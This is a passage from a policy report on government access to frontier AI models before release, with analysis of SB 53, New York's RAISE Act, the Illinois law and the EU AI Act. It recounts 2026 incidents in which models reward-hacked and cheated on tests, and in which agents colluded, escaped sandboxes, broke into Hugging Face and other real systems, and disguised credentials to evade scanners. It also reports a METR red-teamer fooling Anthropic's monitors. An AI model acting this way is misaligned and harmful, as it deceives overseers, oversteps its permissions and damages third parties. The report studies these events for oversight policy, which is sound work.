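Let *g* be the pre-release interval in days and *w* the length of the review window, counted back from release. The developer uses the model for *g* − *w* days before the government sees it, so the missed share of the interval is

(*g* − *w*) / *g*.

If the interval is 120 days and the window is 30, 90 days, or 75% of the interval, pass before the review begins. For the invented model Heron, the share is also about 75% (92 of 122 days). If the window is at least as long as the interval, the missed share is zero. If the developer never releases the model, no review begins and the missed share is 100%.

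| Case | Interval in days | Share missed with a 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months, as with GPT-4 | About 210 | 86% |
| Worked example | 120 | 75% |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5's general release | 105 | 71% |
| Fable 5.1, longest plausible interval | 92 | 67% |
| Mythos Preview to partner access | 42 | 29% |
| Any model in use for 30 days or less | 30 or less | 0% |
| A model the developer never releases | No end date | 100% |

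The length of the window matters as much as the interval. For a 120-day interval, the 14 days that some in the industry wanted would raise the missed share to 88%, while the 90 days in the rejected White House draft would lower it to 25%. These figures give every day equal weight, so they overstate how much work the government misses if only a few engineers have the model in its first weeks. But if thousands of agents start running on the first day, the days before the review may contain most of the work that matters.

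Faster release cycles can raise or lower the share of pre-release use that a testing window misses. If a developer shortens the whole process, so that the interval between first use and release falls from 120 days to 60 and then to 40, a 30-day window before release misses 75%, then 50%, then 25%. This is the most favorable case for a release trigger, because competition alone would close much of the gap. With a 40-day interval, however, testers would start when the model had been in use for only 10 days and its developer might still be changing it.

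If models come out more often but each spends just as long in-house, however, the company spends a larger share of the year using a model that the government has not yet seen. That share is (*g* − *w*) / *c*, where *c* is the number of days between releases, as long as *g* − *w* is no greater than *c*. With a 60-day interval (*g*) and a 30-day window (*w*), a company that releases a model every 120 days has an unseen model in use 25% of the time. The figure is 50% with a release every 60 days and 100% with one every 30 days, even though the government misses only half of each model's interval.

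Anthropic's 2026 releases show why it matters that the start dates for internal use are missing. The company introduced Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 between April 7 and November 9, an average of 72 days apart. If it had used each model in-house for 42 days before release, government access starting 30 days before release would have left it with a model the government had not seen for 12 days in every 72, or 17% of the time. With 92 days of in-house use, the figure would be 62 days in 72, or 86%. These estimates cover only the models Anthropic released. The company had an unseen model in use every day while its staff were also using Model 2.

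## Harm that unreleased models can cause

In January 2025, METR argued that a company can endanger people who will never be its customers merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. An outsider could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act against its developer's wishes. Testing before release suits cars and children's toys, because most of the danger is to the buyer. If METR is right that powerful AI is different, government access that starts shortly before release could come too late to help prevent some harms.

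### Theft, misuse by insiders and loss of control

Theft of a model's weights becomes a risk as soon as they are worth stealing, which can be well before training ends. METR notes that this risk is harder to reverse than the others. A company can end the risks of internal use by switching a model off, but the stored weights can still be stolen. In early April 2026, at least five weeks after its staff first got Mythos Preview, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen security, partly because the model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

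To help prevent theft of a model's weights, an examiner would have to check the developer's security, because testing the model would do almost nothing. The check should preferably happen before the weights become valuable, so mandatory access that starts during training addresses this risk better than access that starts at release.

Employees can misuse a model as soon as they can run it, and versions without safeguards make misuse easier. METR was concerned about employees with ideological or practical motives, and about a few people secretly deciding how to use very powerful systems. Its essay gives no example of either. Tests can show what an insider could do with a model, but an examiner would need usage logs and a list of each person's permissions to find out whether anyone is misusing it. Those records become useful when internal use begins, or earlier if staff can load checkpoints.

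A model that acts against its developer's wishes could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or manipulate people into helping it. METR pointed out that this could happen even during training. In a much milder case in February 2026, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview cheating during reinforcement learning. The model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the assigned task, and was writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared and changed the training tasks.

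Anthropic caught this without outside help and reported no harm to anyone. But an examiner who first tested Mythos Preview in April would have had a version that never went through those three days. The examiner could have learned of the episode only from the training records or Anthropic's own account.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, gives priority to two larger scenarios. One is loss of control, in which a company hands more and more of its research to AI systems with aims of their own, until its staff can no longer check the work. This resembles METR's third route, but it depends on heavy internal use, so the danger would grow over months. Outside access could help if examiners saw what work the systems were doing and who was reviewing it.

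The other scenario is a concentration of economic power that outsiders do not notice. A company could automate its research, pull far ahead of its competitors and release little of what it had built. Testing the model, however early, would not reveal this. Officials would need to know how much of the company's work AI was doing, how the company was dividing its computing power and whether its research was speeding up. Anthropic found in September that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its research pace, which suggests that this scenario has not yet happened there.

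### METR's study of agents inside four companies

In May 2026 METR published a study of whether AI agents inside the companies that built them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, including how they used the models. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an explainer by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides the findings into motive, opportunity and means.

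Agents' motive to misbehave came mostly from the way companies train them. Training rewards an agent for appearing to finish a task, and agents often cheated when the task was very hard. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. An agent running out of computing power could therefore have a reason to take more. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

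Agents had an opportunity to cause harm because many of them had the same permissions as the employees who ran them, and companies did not monitor everything they did. METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile Claude, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But Rein could plan in private, and METR judged that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. METR thought it would be very hard for a current model to disable or fool the monitors, because it has to do its hard thinking in written reasoning, which a monitor can read.

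Agents could obtain about as much computing power as the employee they worked for, run more agents on it and hide this from casual oversight. They were much worse at staying hidden for long. Rein wrote descriptions of 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying which were effective.

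METR concluded that agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. 80,000 Hours went further, writing that models at all four companies now had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one. METR's "plausibly" is the safer wording, since the study found no actual rogue deployment.

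A test just before launch could have measured some of the motive and means, but little of the opportunity, which depends on each company's permissions and monitoring. METR could study opportunity because it saw how the companies were using their models. Its study is good evidence that outsiders can learn something from access during internal use that they cannot learn from a release review. It is weaker evidence about when that access should start, because METR examined the companies over a limited period and did not try to follow any model from its first day of use.

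### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents working on such tasks began leaving messages for one another through a shared software service.

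METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They were mistaken, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

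The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. Some then turned to OpenAI's own systems, and by July 19 they had administrator access to a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert that day led to an investigation, and the company began stopping the evaluation runs. The incident roughly fits METR's conclusion in May, since the agents collaborated for 11 days without authorization but did not withstand a determined effort to stop them.

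Most of this activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to sell and that OpenAI (2026) described as an internal-only research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research investigator who worked on the METR report, estimated its share at about 5%. Partners already had access to GPT-5.6, and by July 22 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was calling Sol "newly released". A third model, from the same family as the still unreleased Astra, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A review tied to release would not have covered the prototype, which did most of the damage.

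The problems began before the July evaluation. In May and June, OpenAI started reinforcement learning on several research models, including the one that later led the attack. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26, an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, 60 days after the note and 46 days after the first unintended internet access.

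Access during training would have given an outside examiner several weeks to notice a problem, but OpenAI had the same chance. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp what it meant. They removed exposed credentials and had the shared service rebuilt, which erased the message board. Evaluations then resumed. A government examiner with the same logs might also have missed the warning, or recognized it but not known whom to tell.

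OpenAI could also have caught the agents with tools it already had. It was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A rule requiring developers to monitor their tests might have prevented this attack without any government access, though officials would still need a way to check that developers were complying.

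The outside investigation covered only part of this history. Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 or later. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the incidents during training, and it could redact nonpublic information. The evidence for the events of May and June, which matter most for deciding when access should begin, is OpenAI's own account.

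OpenAI was training and testing this model when the agents acted, so a duty to provide access that began when staff first used a model for real work might not have applied. To cover such behavior, the law would have to count training and evaluation as use or start the duty earlier.

### Incidents at Anthropic and a pause at OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

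During testing, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour, and then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognized the company was real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not intend to release the research model generally.

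In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, a January break-in involving an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. The July search had missed it. Staff found the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR for outside scrutiny.

All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before release. A government review in the last weeks before launch might have overlapped with some of them, but officials testing their own copy of a model would have needed the company's transcripts to see what another copy was doing in Irregular's tests. The July search was quick, which suggests the information was fairly easy to find once someone looked. Anthropic had been checking only a sample of transcripts from most evaluations, after the fact.

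In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developer intends. But after a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment: they discounted evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. The company was most concerned about Mythos 5, which continued attacking in reruns even when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

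Outside testing before Fable 5's launch examined what customers could make the same underlying model do, and Anthropic's own pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted bounds. Starting such audits earlier would have helped only if someone had thought to include that test.

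Another unreleased model broke restrictions at OpenAI after a limited group of employees had started using it. The model could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it was told to post some results only to an internal Slack channel, but spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them on GitHub. Competitors in a public contest then adopted its method. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's longer work and then restored limited use.

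This incident is the clearest case for access during internal use, because OpenAI's existing tests had missed the behavior and it came to light during real tasks. An examiner who arrived before staff began using the model might have found nothing wrong. The incident also shows a developer catching a problem and acting on it.

| Incident in 2026 | Model | Plans for release | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
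| Unauthorized messages and internet access, May and June | OpenAI research models | None | Reinforcement learning |
| Hugging Face, July | Mainly one OpenAI research model | None | Evaluation |
| Hugging Face, July (about 5% of activity) | GPT-5.6 Sol | With partners since June 26 | Evaluation |
| Escape from restricted environment, disclosed July 20 | OpenAI's long-running model | Unreleased | Limited internal use and evaluation |
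| Break-in, January | Early Opus 4.6 | Released later | Evaluation |
| Break-ins disclosed July 30 | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Intended for customers | Evaluation of a kind run before release |
| Break-in disclosed July 30 | Anthropic research model | No general release planned | Evaluation |

In most of these cases, the models were running without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that the classifiers it sells with Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The same weights can therefore be more dangerous in a company's test environment than in the product it sells, whereas a release trigger is based on the opposite assumption.

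### Limited damage and the risks of testing

So far the damage has been modest. The Record reported that Hugging Face had found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI said that its customers' data was unaffected. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no further case of similar severity. No model in Anthropic's four incidents coordinated with others or tried to hide what it had done.

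Luck may explain some of this. When Anthropic reran its research model from earlier points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have been unusual that the original run stopped. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face did notice, and it made the attack public on July 16, three days before OpenAI's security alert. Developers were therefore only partly responsible for finding these problems, but they did publish long, unflattering accounts without waiting for a government to discover the incidents.

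These episodes are evidence only for METR's third route, and for a fairly mild form of it, since the agents were mostly trying to pass tests. None involved theft, deliberate misuse by an employee or a hidden concentration of power. Someone who thinks better isolation and monitoring will prevent such episodes could accept this evidence and still prefer government access to begin at release. The case for starting earlier is stronger if one doubts that developers will apply these controls everywhere, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had done by July.

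Most of the harm also happened during testing. The developers had removed safeguards and told the models to attack something because they needed to know how dangerous the models were. A government that tests early would have to do the same with models whose behavior nobody yet knows well.

On July 28, during a routine cybersecurity evaluation, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute had run one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 was responsible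 for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

The incident shows that official testers can cause the kind of harm they are trying to prevent. If governments began testing at several points in training, they would run more of these experiments, and each would need secure isolation and live monitoring. The incident is not evidence that danger begins before release, because both developers had already released these models, though not in the configurations that AISI tested.

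Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models in response to the summer's incidents. It resumed them after asking testers to adopt stricter practices, such as sealing off the internet by default and confirming that each challenge has a solution. When access is voluntary, a developer can also choose not to give AISI a model before release. Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to a Financial Times report that Infosecurity Magazine relayed in September.

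Examiners with early access can sometimes read transcripts of past training and evaluation runs instead of running new tests, and reading them cannot set off an attack. OpenAI's transcripts contained warning signs from May onward. But transcripts are hard to read in bulk. METR had to give much of its analysis to AI agents that it considered often unreliable, and its data left out a small fraction of the activity.

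## What enacted laws require for models used only by their developer

OpenAI's records contained the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face attack, but no official had a right to read them. Since 2024, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover some of what a developer does with an unreleased model. Most of their provisions require the company to write its own account of the risks and send it to an agency. A duty to give access would let officials or their testers examine the model or the records themselves. The three states rely almost entirely on reports. The EU can also examine models, but lawyers disagree about whether this power covers a model that never leaves the company.

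### California's quarterly summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

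SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to have the third party evaluate it. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, so it never has to publish one for a model it uses only in-house.

Other provisions cover internal use directly. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy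 a model or "use it extensively internally", which the law does not define.

Every three months, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Late amendments removed that provision and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

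LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, points out in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that a developer can limit what Cal OES learns from a summary by assessing internal use less thoroughly. The developer must still carry out the commitments in its framework, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 gives an official who doubts a summary no right to see the underlying test results or to test the model. The state's Department of Justice could use its general investigative powers after an incident, but these don't give it routine access to models.

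Suppose the developer of Heron, an invented model, sent its summaries to Cal OES at the end of each calendar quarter. The first summary that could cover its engineers' use of the model would arrive on June 30, 51 days after they started. It might describe an outdated version, because a stronger snapshot replaced the first one on June 20. The developer would have to publish its transparency report by July 12, when partner companies get access. If it kept Heron in-house, the state would receive only the summaries and any incident reports.

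### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The duty covers unreleased models, and Cal OES must ask on its reporting form whether the incident involved internal use.

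But few incidents meet the definition. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A third category covers harm on the catastrophic scale described above. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, which counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

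The attack on Hugging Face injured no one and is hard to fit into any of these categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026) used it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for stronger requirements to share information. SB 53 also requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and LawAI notes that public information does not establish whether the OpenAI internal model that did most of the damage passed that threshold.

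California is already reconsidering the definition. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend amendments that would cover loss-of-control incidents like this one. LawAI proposes that developers report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, any theft of unreleased weights and any evasion of the developer's controls, even if no harm results. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. LawAI also wants Cal OES to have the power to compel records and testimony and, with help from outside experts, to examine the systems involved. Under this proposal, Cal OES could compel access to a model before anyone had used it for real work, but only after an incident.

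### New York's registration and Illinois's audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaces the first version with text that closely follows SB 53. It sets the same compute threshold, requires the same framework covering internal use and leaves the same word, "extensively", undefined. Developers also send quarterly summaries, but in New York they need the state's agreement to follow a different schedule.

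New York requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. Both states use the same narrow definition of an incident, so if California would not require a report of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, New York probably would not either.

New York also requires registration. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly within the state without a current disclosure statement, so the duty applies during development, before any internal use or release. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, but it need not mention any models, so officials would not learn from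 it that an internal model exists.

The new office that will administer the law, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It might use this authority to ask for a list of internal models. But the bill's examples are all documents and information, so a rule requiring developers to open models to state testers would be harder to defend. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

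Illinois did adopt an audit requirement, in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no later date for quarterly internal-use summaries or 72-hour incident reports, so these duties appear to start in 2027. Illinois also requires large developers to register and renew the filing every year.

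From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the law's safety provisions, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. DLA Piper (2026) calls this the only third-party audit requirement in any US AI law.

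The auditor could therefore examine how a company manages a model that no customer has seen. This is the closest any of the three states comes to compelled access, but it falls well short. The company picks the auditor, and the state receives a redacted report. The auditor checks whether the company is following its rules, not how dangerous a model is. An auditor might argue that testing a model is "reasonably necessary" to check a promised safeguard, but the act mentions only materials. The audits are also annual, so staff could begin using a model after one audit and retire it before the next.

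The three legislatures had reasons to prefer reports. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules could not keep pace with the technology. Quarterly reporting also means a state doesn't have to decide which day internal use began. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on frontier regulation built around published safety frameworks.

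### California's first year

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., November 10, 2026) examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. More than a year after the law passed, many of the choices the paper discusses are basic, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

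Much of the remaining work Carnegie identifies concerns verification. It says California needs a stronger network of organizations able to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism in SB 53 for checking whether a developer's summary is accurate, which helps explain why verification lags. Carnegie also wants the state to prepare for the full automation of AI research, which would happen largely through internal use. It still regards SB 53 as a critical first step because the law produces evidence that later policies can use.

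So far the public has little of that evidence. Cal OES must start publishing annual reports on January 1, 2027, but these will contain anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The law doesn't require them to cover the internal-use summaries. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Nobody outside the companies and the agency can yet tell whether a quarterly summary has given officials useful warning about an unreleased model.

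According to LawAI, SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't authorize it to share the internal-use summaries. Cal OES would therefore have no clear authority to send a worrying summary to CAISI, which has staff who can test the model. New York's law avoids this problem by letting the state's office send summaries to other government bodies.

### Does internal use count under the EU AI Act?

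The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system is a working setup built around it, such as a coding assistant with an interface, tools and permissions. Legislators first wrote the Act for systems and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The two sets of rules don't fit together well, which causes much of the dispute about internal use.

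Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out the case for applying the Act to models used only by their developer. The Act covers providers that put AI systems into service (Article 2(1)(a)), which includes supplying a system "for own use" in the EU (Article 3(11)). A coding agent that a company builds for its own engineers in Dublin would fit that definition.

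This brings the system under the Act. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply to it. Apollo argues that most internal use by frontier developers would bring the model under the Act, because they rarely use a bare model for serious work and instead connect it to tools and give it permissions.

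Apollo finds other ways the Act might apply to companies whose models run outside the EU. The Act also covers deployers located in the EU, which might include a foreign developer's European staff, and providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. Probably none of these arguments would cover a model that an American company used only in California, with no European staff involved and no output used in the EU.

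The contrary reading is based on the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which uses "placing on the market" for general-purpose models and "putting into service" only for systems. If legislators had wanted internal use of a model to trigger the model rules, they could have used "putting into service" for models too. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't create a duty that the article lacks. Recital 97 also excludes a provider's purely internal processes from the model rules if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

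Apollo's interpretation seems to better fit a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used with tools to do commercially valuable work. But Apollo calls the question open, and Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries as untested. After the Hugging Face attack, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* summarized the Act as essentially applying only to models on the EU market, while acknowledging arguments for a broader reach. A developer could therefore defend the narrow reading.

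Two research exemptions complicate the broad reading. One, Article 2(6), excludes models and systems that a provider builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo reads this narrowly, because Recital 25 separates scientific research from research aimed at products. On this reading, a model trained to have a particular fault so that scientists can study it would qualify, but one that helps build the next commercial model would not. The European Commission could adopt a wider definition. Whether the exemption covered OpenAI's research prototype, the main model in the Hugging Face attack, would depend on whether the company had also built or used it for product work.

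Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Apollo argues that the article doesn't exempt internal use, because a company using a system for its own work has already put it into service. Even so, the article could exclude much of what went wrong in 2026, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved during training and evaluation, and a company could plausibly call both testing or development.

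### What the Code of Practice asks for before release

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission considers it an adequate way to show compliance. For models with systemic risk, Measure 1.2 of its safety chapter requires signatories to assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. They must re-evaluate a model after certain changes to its training compute, the compute it uses to produce answers, or its tools and permissions. Commitment 9 requires them to track, document and report serious incidents throughout the lifecycle.

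Signatories must give the AI Office their most informative document, the Model Report, when they place a model on the market. It contains detailed evaluation results and a description of the model's capabilities. Kwon and Casper found that for a model that stays in-house, officials would mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its processes. A signatory may therefore have tested a model several times before the AI Office sees any detailed results. The company also judges whether a later change is material enough to require an updated report.

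The Code's commitment to cover a model's whole life also applies only to models within the Act's scope. This limit matters little for a model that a company plans to sell in Europe, since the company will have to show at launch what it did beforehand. If the company never plans to sell the model, its duties under the Code depend on the same disputed question of whether internal use brings a model within the Act's scope.

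OpenAI told the AI Office about the 2026 Hugging Face attack. LawAI argues that the duty to report it probably arose through GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on July 9. In LawAI's view, the internal model behind most of the activity "could not have triggered the obligation on its own". Once Sol brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI had to include the internal model because a report without it would have left out the main cause.

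It is also unclear whether the attack was a "serious incident". The Act's definition includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, add serious cybersecurity breaches. In May, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a registry for software written in Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

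### The AI Office's power to evaluate a model

Article 92 of the Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model. The Office can check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested proves insufficient, or investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

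The AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Artificial Intelligence Annual Guide 2025* expected the Office to start with requests for information and possibly move on to formal investigations. This would follow the order in Article 92, under which the Office can evaluate a model for compliance after documents have failed to settle the question.

| Law | Date of effect | What officials receive about a model used only in-house | Right to examine the model |
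|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; redacted audit reports | None for the state; private auditors see "materials" |
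| EU AI Act | Model duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Safety framework and incident reports, if the Act covers the model | Yes, if the Act covers the model |

Article 92 is the only provision in these laws that could compel a developer to let a government test a model it uses only internally. Once the Act covers a model, the AI Office can ask for access at any time if it has grounds, so how early it could ask depends on how the dispute over internal use is resolved. If Apollo is right and Heron's developer had engineers in the EU, the power would start on May 10, when they began writing code with the model. On the narrow reading, it would start on July 12 if any of the partner companies were in the EU. Otherwise it would start on September 9, 122 days after first use, or not at all if the developer never released Heron.

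LawAI mentions a view between these two, under which the Act's duties would apply throughout the development of any model that a company intends to sell in the EU, but the Commission could enforce them only after launch. Heron's developer would then have duties during training, but no official could check its compliance until the model was on sale.

Even on Apollo's reading, the AI Office would have to know about a model before it could request access to it. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which could alert it to some internal models. But a developer convinced that the Act does not cover internal use might not send that notice.

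## Defining and detecting the start of internal use

A law that gives officials access from a model's first internal use needs a way to identify the day that use began. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview created a clear starting date, but other models may reach a company's staff more gradually. Engineers might try a snapshot on a few tasks, some might keep using it, and someone might connect it to the company's code. A month later, the team might struggle to work without it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that there is probably no natural moment for a developer to report on an internal model.

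### Why existing rules fit internal use badly

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper examined this difficulty in the EU AI Act, the California and New York laws, and the Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps, which they attribute to assumptions that lawmakers borrowed from product regulation: that a company develops a product before deploying it, and that the risk begins when the product reaches the market.

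One gap is unclear scope. A model that helps to build its successor is doing research and operational work at once, so a company could reasonably call the activity research and a regulator could reasonably call it use. The Senate bill applies to anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and lawyers could argue either way about whether that covers a model that only automates its developer's own research.

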